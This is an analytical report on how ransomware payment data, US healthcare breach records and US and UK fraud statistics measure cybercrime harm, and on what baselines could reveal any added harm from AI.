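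Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, traced $820 million in payments for 2025, 8% less than the $892 million for 2024. But the 2024 figure included a year of revisions, while the 2025 figure was a first estimate. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so its first estimates rose by 0.9%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, and $900 million would be 0.9% more than the revised 2024 figure.

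Total payments were therefore about flat in 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, a rival of Chainalysis, also found them steady, at around $850 million. Chainalysis published its first estimates for 2024 and 2025 early in the following year, so if it keeps to that schedule, a total for 2026, including the record third quarter, is still some months away.

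Official data give some support to Chainalysis's estimate of $1.1 billion in ransomware payments worldwide in 2023. FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects reports of suspicious transactions, also found $1.1 billion for 2023, and a lower total for 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). Because FinCEN depends on reports from American financial institutions, the match suggests that Chainalysis's worldwide figure was, if anything, too low.

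Ransoms are also only a small part of the harm. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped car production in several countries and did about $2.5 billion of damage, three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced that year.

### Cases that response firms handle

Coveware helps extortion victims investigate, negotiate and decide whether to pay, and it publishes data on what its clients did. The data can include payments that never become public, but they leave out victims who handle an attack alone or hire someone else. Each firm also has a different set of clients. In the second quarter of 2026, criminals working alone and ShinyHunters, a group that steals data, led Coveware's list of attackers. Arete (2026) listed Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom as its top three for the first half of the year.

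Coveware's owner, Veeam, sells backup software. Backups make it easier to refuse a ransom, so both companies benefit if refusal looks normal. Coveware also has a reason to alarm potential clients. Its latest quarterly report opens with a letter to law-firm partners that it labels "Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt", a style it says it almost never uses.

In the third quarter of 2026, Coveware's average payment fell by 45% while its median rose by 167%. Swings of this size are common in its data:

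| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $1.13 million | $400,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $377,000 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $681,000 | $300,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

The first row comes from Coveware by Veeam (2025) and the third from Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026). The figures for Q3 2025 and Q1 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes Coveware published a quarter later. Over these six quarters, the highest average is five times the lowest, and the latest median is the same as the first.

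The average ransom payment is based on a small sample, mainly because few victims pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) breaks down second-quarter cases by industry and company size, and every percentage matches a whole number out of 99 (17.2% is 17 cases, and 35.4% is 35), so the quarter probably had about 99 cases. If a fifth of them ended in payment, the average comes from only about 20 ransoms, and a single $20 million ransom would add about $1 million to it.

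An invented example with five payments per quarter reproduces the latest swing. In the first quarter, victims pay $50,000, $100,000, $150,000, $300,000 and $8.8 million, so the average is $1.88 million and the median is $150,000. In the next quarter, five different victims pay $100,000, $300,000, $400,000, $500,000 and $3.8 million. The average falls to $1.02 million because the largest payment is smaller, and the median rises to $400,000 because the median payment now comes from a different kind of company.

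Similarly, Coveware attributes the high average payment in the second quarter of 2026 to a few unusually large payments, mainly by law firms from which the Silent Ransom Group had stolen client records. It interprets the third-quarter figures as a sign that gangs were demanding more from mid-sized firms while large ones resisted. That may be true, but a change in the mix of Coveware's clients could produce the same numbers.

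The payment rate is steadier because every case counts equally, however large the ransom. Coveware reports that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter ended without payment, which puts the payment rate close to its historic low. But with 99 cases and a true payment rate of 20%, chance alone could move the result by about 8 percentage points either way. Coveware rightly treats the slight rise in the payment rate since the second quarter as normal variation.

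### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 3,611 ransomware complaints for 2025, with losses of $32.3 million. That is just under $9,000 per complaint, far too little for a crime that can close a factory. The total would cover 31 ransom payments at Coveware's latest average.

The FBI warns that its own total is "artificially low", even though a police agency might benefit from showing a large crime problem. The FBI says the total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. It adds that some victims report no loss, and others go directly to an FBI field office, whose cases the total excludes.

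For 2023, the FBI recorded $59.6 million in ransomware losses, but FinCEN found $1.1 billion in payments, about 18 times as much, so the FBI's figure misses most of the losses. MGM Resorts alone put the damage from its 2023 attack at over $100 million, although it paid no ransom, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

Multiplying the FBI's losses by 18 would not solve the problem, because the share it records keeps changing:

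| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Payments traced by Chainalysis | FBI figure as a share of Chainalysis's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $59.6 million | $1.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 2024 | $12.5 million | $892 million | 1.4% |
| 2025 | $32.3 million | $820 million | 3.9% |

Applying the multiplier of 18 to the FBI's 2024 total gives about $230 million, roughly a quarter of what Chainalysis traced. The choice of series also changes any estimate of AI's effect. A 5% uplift would add $1.6 million to the FBI's total for 2025, but $41 million to Chainalysis's.

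The number of complaints is a more useful baseline than the dollar losses, which fluctuate widely. Complaints rose by 12% in 2024 and 14% in 2025.

### Why attacks can rise while payment rates fall

The number of victims listed on leak sites rose by 50% in 2025, according to the tracker eCrime.ch. Chainalysis estimates that only 28% of victims paid that year, possibly the lowest share ever. The obvious interpretation is that gangs attacked more organisations but earned no more money, because more victims had backups or had learned not to trust criminals' promises.

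But a lower payment rate can itself lengthen the list. Gangs mostly name victims who refuse to pay, so more refusals lead to more names, as a speaker points out in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less*. If gangs attack 1,000 firms and 40% pay, they list the other 600. If they attack 1,000 firms the next year and only 20% pay, they list 800, which is a third more with no increase in attacks.

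To separate the two effects, an analyst needs a source that counts victims whether or not they pay. *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell saw 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025, though an insurer that gains customers will see more attacks anyway. Complaints to the FBI rose by only 14%. Attacks probably increased in 2025, but perhaps by much less than 50%.

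The evidence is better for the third quarter of 2026, when gangs very likely did attack more often. Comparitech's count rose by 27% over the previous quarter and Check Point's by 32%. The payment rates Coveware reported went up slightly at the same time, so more victims refusing to pay can't easily explain the rise. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) also found 38% more reported ransomware incidents than in the second quarter.

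Coker suggests AI as a possible explanation. Leak sites can't confirm this, since they list the victims but not how the gangs got in. Complaints hardly help either, because only 16 of the FBI's 3,611 ransomware complaints for 2025 mentioned AI.

Flat ransom payments don't show that harm is flat, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems and may lose weeks of business. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack, found that the median payment fell while the average cost of recovery rose. If AI led to more attacks and better backups led to more refusals, total payments could stay level while victims lost more.

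### Data extortion and changing gangs

Many gangs now steal data without locking any systems, which is quicker and requires less skill. This changes the official figures even if the number of victims stays the same. The FBI defines ransomware as software that blocks access to a computer until someone pays. A company that has only had data stolen fits better under "data breach", where reported losses were $435 million in 2025, or under "extortion", which consists largely of threats to publish intimate images. FinCEN likewise counts malware that makes files or systems unusable. Leak sites list victims of data theft alongside those whose systems were locked.

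The shift also lowers the average payment rate. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when the gang had stolen data without locking their systems. If 35% of victims with locked systems pay, and data-only cases grow from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall rate falls from 31% to 23%, even though victims in each group are as likely to pay as before.

The shift away from encryption may not last. Sophos found that encryption was becoming more common again, and Coveware expects some gangs to return to it because victims are more likely to pay when their files are locked. Official ransomware counts could then rise without any increase in extortion.

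A single break-in can also add several names to a leak site. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data after an attack in June 2026. The gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to get ransoms from them too. Comparing the number of names from this attack with the one name from an older attack on a single firm would confuse the number of organisations under threat with the number of break-ins.

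Ransomware gangs keep breaking up and changing names. Several large ones stopped posting victims in the second quarter of 2025, and the number of listed victims fell to 6% below the monthly average of the previous year, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). Some of that fall may have been a real drop in crime, but when a gang closes, its hackers can join another. Their victims are then listed under a different gang's name, or aren't listed until the new gang opens a site.

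In the third quarter of 2026, ransomware groups claimed victims under 117 names, 42 of them new. Pogorelec reports that the ten busiest groups' share of all listed victims had dropped to 49%, from 71% at the start of the year. Trackers now have to find many more small sites, so a change in how well they search can look like a change in crime. The group DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, and these were apparently older cases that raised the third-quarter total without adding any attacks in that quarter.

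### Which figures suit which question

| Question | Most suitable source | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Are gangs attacking more often? | One tracker's leak-site count, checked against incidents that victims report to insurers and response firms | More refusals lengthen the list |
| How much do gangs earn? | Blockchain totals, after a year of revisions | Unidentified addresses |
| How often do victims pay? | Response firms' payment rates over several quarters, separated by type of attack | Each firm has its own mix of clients |
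| Are more American victims coming forward? | The number of complaints to the FBI | Data-only cases may fall under other headings |
| How much does ransomware cost its victims? | None of the four; victimisation surveys that include recovery costs | A few very large losses |

Estimating AI's added harm requires an answer to the last question, and combining the other sources doesn't provide one. For example, multiplying Check Point's 2,830 victims by a 20% payment rate and Coveware's average payment of $1.03 million gives about $580 million for the quarter, or $2.3 billion a year, nearly three times what Chainalysis traced for 2025. Most victims listed on leak sites have not paid, and Coveware's clients pay far more than typical victims. Coveware's median payment was $325,000 in the last quarter of 2025, while Chainalysis's median for the year was about $60,000.

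## What do healthcare breach records measure?

Most ransomware figures come from gangs, companies that sell security services, or victims who choose to come forward. American healthcare has a better source because reporting is compulsory. A hospital, clinic or health insurer that discovers a breach of patient data affecting 500 or more people must tell the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) within 60 days, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. HHS publishes these reports on a website called the Breach Portal, because a 2009 law requires it to make them public.

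Breach reporting in other industries falls mostly under state laws, which vary. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 publish what they receive.

### What an entry contains

Each entry on the portal gives the organisation's name, state and type, the number of people affected, the date of the report, the kind of breach and where the data was. One entry from August 2026 is for Longview ER Operations, a Texas healthcare provider, with 501 people affected by a hacking incident on a network server (HHS Office for Civil Rights). The portal has no column for the date of the attack, how the attackers got in or the cost. Ransomware, phishing and plain data theft all fall under "Hacking/IT Incident".

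Some recorded breaches are not crimes. The HIPAA Journal's *June 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026) includes an insurer whose employees gave some healthcare providers access to the wrong portal, and paper records thrown out with the ordinary rubbish.

The report can also come long after the attack. The largest healthcare breach reported in the first half of 2026 was at TriZetto Provider Solutions, a billing company. Intruders had access to its records from November 2024, but the company noticed only in October 2025 and reported the breach in February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Biggest healthcare data breaches reported to OCR in 2026, so far* (2026). An analyst who went by the report date might link the breach to the AI models of 2026, although the intrusion began more than a year before them.

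### Breaches at suppliers

When criminals break into a company that serves many healthcare providers, each provider can report the breach itself or let the company report it. Suppose attackers steal data from a billing company with 40 client clinics. The portal shows one entry if the company reports for all of them, and up to 40 if each clinic reports separately. In the second case, the portal does not list clinics with fewer than 500 affected patients.

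Suppliers filed 3 of the 47 breach reports in April 2026, but 11 of the breaches happened at suppliers, according to The HIPAA Journal's *April 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026). The difference between who files a report and where the breach happened explains why two figures for the first half of the year seem to conflict. Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026) attributes 11% of breaches to suppliers because it counts who filed the report. Rosanes (2026), in *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*, gives 43%, using The HIPAA Journal's analysis of where breaches happened. That share averaged 20% between 2009 and 2017. As criminals get more of their data from suppliers, the number of reports depends more on who files them and becomes a worse guide to the number of break-ins.

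### Two counts from one portal

On 5 June 2026, Medcurity, which sells compliance software, found 283 healthcare breaches for the year so far. Four days later, TechTarget found only 189.

The portal lists cases under investigation separately from archived cases. Medcurity counted both lists, and TechTarget probably counted only the cases under investigation. TechTarget's 189 breaches can't be the full total, because The HIPAA Journal counted 252 for January to April alone. Medcurity's breaches affected 20.5 million people and TechTarget's more than 19 million, so the 94 breaches missing from TechTarget's count affected fewer than 16,000 people each on average, against about 100,000 for the other 189. This difference also fits the explanation, because the department may close small cases sooner.

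The higher count was also too low. The HIPAA Journal later counted 64 breaches for May, bringing the January to May total to 316. HHS checks each report before posting it, usually within 14 days, so an early count always misses the latest reports. Medcurity allowed for the remaining days of June and concluded that breaches were running 22% below the first half of 2025. The HIPAA Journal included later entries and found a fall of only 6.4%.

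Late additions affect longer periods too:

| Period | Early count | Later count | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 725 | 742 | 2% |
| First half of 2025 | 379 | About 419 | 11% |
| January 2026 | 46 | 55 | 20% |
| March 2026 | 66 | 71 | 8% |

The 2024 figures come from Security Magazine's *Top 20 Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*. The early count for 2025 comes from HIPAA Guide's *Biggest Healthcare Data Breaches in H1 2025* (2025), and the later count comes from Medcurity. The 2026 figures come from The HIPAA Journal's monthly reports for January through April.

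The federal government's 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025 made the delay much worse, because HHS posted nothing during it and then had to clear a backlog. By 31 December the portal showed only 28 breaches for October, the lowest monthly total since May 2020, according to The HIPAA Journal's *October 2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report*. Someone who compared that figure with the 71 breaches in March 2026 would see an apparent 2.5-fold increase in five months and might attribute it to an AI model released in between.

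### The trend up to mid-2026

The latest full monthly report lists 66 breaches for June 2026. Adding May and June to the 252 for January to April gives 382 for the half-year, close to the early count of 379 for the first half of 2025, which suggests that breaches are about flat. The 6.4% fall comes from comparing a recent count with one that has had a year of additions. Breaches are still about twice as frequent as in 2018, when organisations reported roughly one a day. Paubox's *HIPAA Breach Report for August 2026* (2026) gives only an early count for July of 32 entries, which will probably rise.

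Other trackers count healthcare breaches differently:

| Tracker | Healthcare breaches, first half of 2026 | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| The HIPAA Journal | 382 | Almost 34 million |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | 509 | 20.2 million |
| Identity Theft Resource Center | 281 | 11.7 million |

The last row comes from The HIPAA Journal's *Report Shows Surge in Malicious Insider Incidents; Mega Data Breaches* (2026). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also collects state filings, which can include breaches too small for the federal portal. The Identity Theft Resource Center reported an increase from 270 breaches the year before, so the trackers disagree even on the direction of the trend. A 5% change caused by AI would be smaller than the differences between these trackers.

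### The Change Healthcare attack

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, processes the claims that doctors and hospitals send to insurers. Attackers were inside its systems from 17 to 20 February 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Affects Over 100 Million People*. They stole data and used ransomware, and UnitedHealth paid them $22 million.

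Claims processing was offline or impaired for a long time. Many practices rely on steady insurance payments to cover wages and supplies, so the attack left them short of cash, according to Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025). The company restored most systems by late April 2024, but practices still had financial and administrative problems from the attack more than two years after it, according to *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024, updated June 2026) by the AAFP, the family doctors' association.

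On 19 July 2024, Change Healthcare reported to HHS that its breach had affected 500 people, a placeholder equal to the smallest number that puts a breach on the portal. The company later raised the number to 100 million, then 190 million, and on 31 July 2025 to 192.7 million, more than half the US population. This last figure probably still contains duplicates. The company told state attorneys general that it could not remove them all because name spellings varied (TechTarget).

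When The HIPAA Journal first compiled its figures for July 2024, the portal showed 1.2 million people affected. The total for that month is now over 200 million (The HIPAA Journal, 2025). Neither number measures the harm from the outage. Unpaid claims caused that harm, and it would have happened even if the attackers had stolen no data.

Large revisions are still common. Nine of the 66 breaches in June 2026 had totals of 500 or 501 people affected, which are often placeholders. Conduent, a back-office supplier, told HHS in 2025 that a breach had affected 42,616 people, then told Oregon the number was more than 10.5 million. It later reported almost 14.8 million in Texas alone. In October 2026 the count for a breach at Oracle Health reached nearly 20 million, far above earlier filings (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*).

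### Why the number of people affected is a poor yearly measure

Across all industries, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 breaches in the first half of 2026, 10% fewer than the 2,184 a year earlier. Yet the number of people affected rose from 142.8 million to 343.1 million.

One breach accounts for the increase. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform that the company Instructure runs for more than 8,000 schools, universities and other institutions. They claimed to have data on 275 million users, and the same figure appeared in one Wisconsin filing. Without this breach the total is about 68 million, less than half the previous year's.

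Nobody has verified the extortion gang's figure of 275 million for the Canvas breach. Instructure says Canvas has more than 30 million users, though records of former users could explain some of the gap. Only fifteen filings in four states mention the breach, and the two that give their own count add up to about 18,400 people. The national yearly trend therefore depends on whether an analyst believes the gang's figure.

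Yearly totals also count each exposure separately, so a person whose data leaks in three breaches counts three times. The number of breaches is the steadier baseline, despite its late additions and the problem with suppliers.

### Is an exposed record a harm?

According to Instructure, the Canvas data included usernames, email addresses, course names and messages, but no passwords, dates of birth or financial information. Many healthcare breaches expose Social Security numbers and diagnoses, but a count of people affected gives both kinds of breach the same weight.

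There is a good case for calling the exposure of a medical history a harm even if no money is stolen. A patient can't change a past diagnosis the way they can cancel a stolen card, and may reasonably mind that strangers have read it. But this harm is hard to price, and a fifth leak of the same address probably does much less damage than the first. If a criminal uses the data to steal, the loss belongs in the fraud statistics, so an analyst who assigns a cost to each exposed record and then adds fraud losses may count the same harm twice.

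Attacks that stop a hospital from working can do more serious harm. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The portal's records were not enough to identify these attacks, so they combined them with commercial threat data and news reports. They linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

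Patient numbers at attacked hospitals fell by 17% to 25% in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. To measure deaths, the researchers compared the death rate of patients who were in hospital when staff discovered the attack with that of patients who had left in the previous five weeks. They then subtracted the same difference at other hospitals in the state, because people with long stays are sicker and more likely to be in hospital on any given day. For example, if the difference was 4 percentage points at the other hospitals and 4.8 at the attacked hospital, they would attribute 0.8 points to the attack.

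By this method, attacks raised the share of patients who died in hospital by 0.77 percentage points, a relative increase of 21%, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.07). Compared with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. It was 1.28 to 1.87 points in the 31 attacks where the news reported diverted ambulances or delayed care.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) have since published the study in *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. They estimate the increase in hospital deaths at 34% to 38%, according to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2026) reproduced.

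The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. If that measure includes patients who died in hospital, some of the extra deaths may have been among very ill people who would have died within weeks anyway. The 30-day estimate may also be too imprecise to show a real increase.

Studies differ on whether the harm spreads to nearby hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals took in most of the displaced patients without an increase in deaths. But Pham, Loo and colleagues linked an attack to changes in the number and outcomes of cardiac arrests at neighbouring hospitals (*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*). Both findings could be right, because an average over dozens of attacks and all kinds of patients can hide an effect on emergencies where minutes matter.

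Security measures can also harm patients. An earlier study found that deaths among heart-attack patients rose in the months and years after a hospital had a data breach. It attributed the increase to security changes hospitals made afterwards, according to Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?*.

If AI mainly helped attackers cause more hospital outages, more patients could die without any increase in the number of exposed records. Estimating that harm requires a count of serious outages, which the portal doesn't provide.

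### Missing causes

Breach notices increasingly leave out how the attack happened. The Identity Theft Resource Center tracked 1,803 data compromises across all industries in the first half of 2026, and only 24% of the notices described the method, the lowest share it has recorded (*A Peak Behind the Numbers*, 2026). In 2021 the share was 93%.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse classifies breaches more broadly, by whether the cause was hacking, an accident, an insider or a lost device. It could not determine the cause of 34% of breaches, up from 23% in 2022. The share rose partly because agencies publish fewer full notification letters and partly because the letters have become less informative.

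Trends in any one attack method are unreliable because companies now disclose the method less often. If phishing caused 100 breaches a year and companies disclosed the method at the overall rate, the records would show 93 phishing breaches in 2021 and 24 in 2026, an apparent fall of 74%.

The missing detail in breach notices also makes it very hard to attribute breaches to AI. From about three quarters of the notices, an analyst can't tell whether the attackers used phishing, let alone whether a chatbot wrote the email. The analyst also can't safely assume that AI played a role in the same share of these breaches as of the well-described ones, since companies that disclose the method may have suffered different attacks from those that don't.

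The Identity Theft Resource Center nevertheless attributes part of a rise in zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before the maker has a fix, to AI. It counted 14 in the first half of 2026, compared with 17 in all of 2025. The explanation is plausible because AI tools find such flaws quickly, but numbers this small could rise by chance. Investigators would have to find out how the attackers discovered each flaw to test the explanation.

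## What do fraud statistics measure?

Criminals often use stolen records to commit fraud, which accounts for most of the money that victims report losing. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, received 1,008,597 complaints with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI classes 452,868 of these complaints as fraud, with losses of $17.7 billion, or 85% of all reported losses.

Fraud dominates reported losses partly because its victims can tell how much they lost. Someone who sends $50,000 to a fake investment fund knows the amount. A factory closed by ransomware may not know its loss for months, and the FBI's ransomware figure normally omits most of that loss. The 85% therefore overstates fraud's share of the harm, though nobody knows by how much.

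The FBI's $17.7 billion fraud total also includes extortion, identity theft and counterfeit goods, but excludes phishing and personal data breaches, which account for another $1.5 billion. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so if a phishing email leads to a fake invoice, the loss appears under either phishing or business email compromise.

### Which frauds depend on persuasion

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss | What the criminal has to do |
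|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | Win trust, often over a long exchange of messages |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | Pass as an executive or supplier |
| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | Pose as a company's support staff |
| Romance and similar | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | Keep up a false relationship |
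| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 | Pose as an official |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 | Sell goods that never arrive, or take goods without paying |
| Card and cheque | 18,774 | $283 million | $15,100 | Use stolen payment details |

The first five types account for $15.6 billion, about three quarters of reported losses, and all five depend on convincing somebody. AI could probably help most with investment and romance fraud, where much of the work is conversation, often in a language that isn't the scammer's own. The FBI notes that chatbots can quickly produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Cloned voices suit the impersonation frauds.

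It is less clear how much AI could help with business email compromise. AI can write a convincing email from the boss, but the criminal often needs access to a real email account and always needs somewhere to receive the money. Card fraud depends mainly on stolen details. This ranking is a judgement about where AI could help. Victims mentioned AI in only about 2% of all complaints.

### Scam compounds and cryptocurrency

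There were other reasons for investment fraud to grow. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to forced-labour compounds in Southeast Asia. Cryptocurrency lets the gangs collect money from victims abroad without needing a bank to approve a large transfer to them. It was involved in 72% of the payments that investment fraud victims described.

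Outsiders can't see the compounds' accounts, so researchers infer revenue from the number of workers. A United Nations estimate puts the scam networks' revenue at $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year. A workforce of 250,000 would produce exactly this range if each worker brought in $300 to $400 a day:

- 250,000 × $300 × 365 days = $27.4 billion
- 250,000 × $400 × 365 days = $36.5 billion

Assuming that everyone takes one day off a week lowers the range to about $23–31 billion. The number of workers affects the estimate more. The United States Institute of Peace's much higher estimate uses a similar daily figure but implies about 500,000 workers.

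This method is a poor way to detect an effect of AI. If chatbots let each worker handle twice as many victims and bring in twice as much, an analyst who kept using the old figure for daily revenue per worker would see no change. If the bosses instead replaced half their workers with chatbots and earned the same as before, revenue would appear to halve.

### Complaints, bank records and surveys

The FBI's figures come from complaints. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, collects its own reports, which included $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024. A victim can complain to both agencies, so adding their totals would count some losses twice.

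Victims also cannot report fraud they have not noticed. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. A better warning campaign could therefore raise the number of complaints while lowering the amount stolen.

Britain has two other kinds of count. One comes from UK Finance, the trade body for banks and payment firms, which collects its members' records. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts 2025 losses at £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases. Unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, accounted for £703 million. The other £576 million was authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. A case is one card or account that lost money, so a thief who uses two of one person's cards creates two cases, and a failed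 attempt creates none.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is based on face-to-face interviews about crimes people experienced in the past 12 months. It found 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. The survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes or student halls, and its headline figure doesn't measure how much money was lost.

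The latest British figures point in several directions:

| Measure | Period | Level | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: fraud incidents | Year to June 2026 | 4.5 million | +11% |
| Bank records: unauthorised cases | First half of 2026 | 1.64 million | −17% |
| Bank records: unauthorised losses | First half of 2026 | £343.5 million | −2% |
| Bank records: APP losses | First half of 2026 | £316 million | +22% |
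| Direct reports to the national fraud service | Year to June 2026 | 348,944 | +15% |
| Bank reports passed to that service | Year to June 2026 | About 1 million | +79% |

The bank figures for 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), and the others come from the ONS. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that the fraud-prevention body Cifas separately counted over 220,000 cases, a record for the first half of a year.

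The survey and the bank records conflict partly because they cover different periods. The survey's latest interviews cover crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, so they include much of 2025, when unauthorised cases in the bank records rose by 11%. The fall in early 2026 may show up in the survey later.

The number of fraud cases can also rise without a matching rise in losses. According to UK Finance, the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025 as criminals moved to many small thefts. In 2025, card fraud cases rose by 11% while losses barely changed, so a survey that counts incidents would show an increase that a total in pounds would not.

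The ONS attributes the 79% jump mainly to increased engagement with UK Finance's members rather than to more crime. It also warns that some of the 15% rise in direct reports comes from improvements to the reporting system, which the City of London Police replaced in December 2025.

Revisions can also change the apparent trend. The bank figures for 2024 first showed losses flat at £1.17 billion and APP cases down by 20%, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. Neighbourhood Watch reported that the crime survey showed fraud up by 33% that year. UK Finance has since revised its 2024 figures, which now show losses of £1.23 billion, 5% more than in 2023, and APP cases almost level. Total cases, including card fraud, rose by 24%, which is much closer to the survey's figure. An analyst who had used the first version to argue that AI was not helping scammers would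 have relied on a fall in APP cases that the revision removed.

### What the types of scam show

APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. UK Finance said that AI had lowered the barrier to entry for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. AI may well have contributed, but the breakdown by type doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation:

| Type of APP scam | Losses in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
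|---|---|---|
| Investment | £221.5 million | +40% |
| Purchase | £118.1 million | +20% |
| Advance fee | £58.4 million | +65% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £55.5 million | −18% |
| Invoice and mandate | £41.3 million | −4% |
| Romance | £39.2 million | +23% |
| Other impersonation | £36.9 million | −1% |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | £5.6 million | −53% |

Losses to bank and chief executive impersonation fell, even though cloned voices and polished emails should help criminals with both. Cases of police and bank impersonation have fallen by 80% since 2021. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, credits public campaigns and warnings during payment. It has an interest in that explanation, but the pattern supports it. Banks can check whether an account belongs to the name the customer typed, which catches a criminal posing as someone else. The check does little when the customer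 intends to pay the fake investment company.

Impersonation scams might have fallen further without AI, but payment checks and public awareness can evidently outweigh whatever it adds.

The increase in investment scams is hard to date. Banks record a loss when they confirm the fraud, and victims can take years to realise what has happened. Many of the cases in the 2025 figures began earlier, so their victims may have met the scammer before the AI tools of 2025 existed.

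### Money lost, frozen and refunded

UK Finance reports gross losses, which include money that victims later get back. For APP fraud it also publishes the amount returned:

| Year | Gross APP losses | Returned to victims | Left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7 million | £174.7 million | £246.0 million |
| 2024 | £484.0 million | £271.7 million | £212.3 million |
| 2025 | £576.4 million | £354.3 million | £222.1 million |

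Gross losses rose by 37% between 2020 and 2025, while the amount left with victims fell by 10%. That fall does not show that criminals kept less. A victim's bank may refund the money at its own expense, in which case the criminal keeps what was stolen, or it may recover the money from the criminal's account. The published figure for returned money combines these refunds and recoveries, so we cannot work out from it how much criminals kept.

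Gross losses are the safer of the two measures for estimating AI's added harm. If AI helped criminals steal an extra £50 million and banks refunded £30 million of it from their own funds, victims' losses after refunds would rise by only £20 million, although victims and banks together had lost £50 million.

Refund rules can change the number of recorded cases too. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most APP victims, up to £85,000 each, when the payment goes to a British account. People who expect a refund have a reason to tell their bank, so some of the 7% rise in APP cases in 2025 may be due to more reporting.

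The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, and fraudulent international payments doubled in 2025, from 5,983 to 12,312. Criminals may have moved to payments that banks have less reason to stop. But growth in overseas investment scams would produce the same increase, and we can't tell the two apart from the totals.

American victims have less protection of this kind, though the FBI tries to stop payments before the criminal withdraws the money. In 2025 its recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. Frozen money is not yet back with its owner. The 58% applies only to the cases the team took up, where speed matters a great deal. The frozen sum equals about 3% of all losses victims reported to the FBI that year.

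### Choosing a baseline

UK Finance's series on criminals who pose as police or bank staff is a good choice for tracking one type of crime in one country. The banks use agreed definitions and publish both cases and gross losses back to 2020. Victims of this scam usually find out sooner than victims of investment fraud, so the records are closer to the date of the crime. Cloned voices and fluent scripts could also plausibly help these criminals. The crime survey is a useful check on the direction of fraud overall, but its categories are too broad to isolate this scam.

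The latest figure, 6,016 cases in 2025, would still be a poor baseline for 2026 without adjustment, because cases fell by 26% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Another 23% fall would bring them to about 4,650. If the 2026 count were 6,016 again, an analyst who expected no change would find no added harm, while one who expected the decline to continue would find almost 1,400 extra cases to explain.

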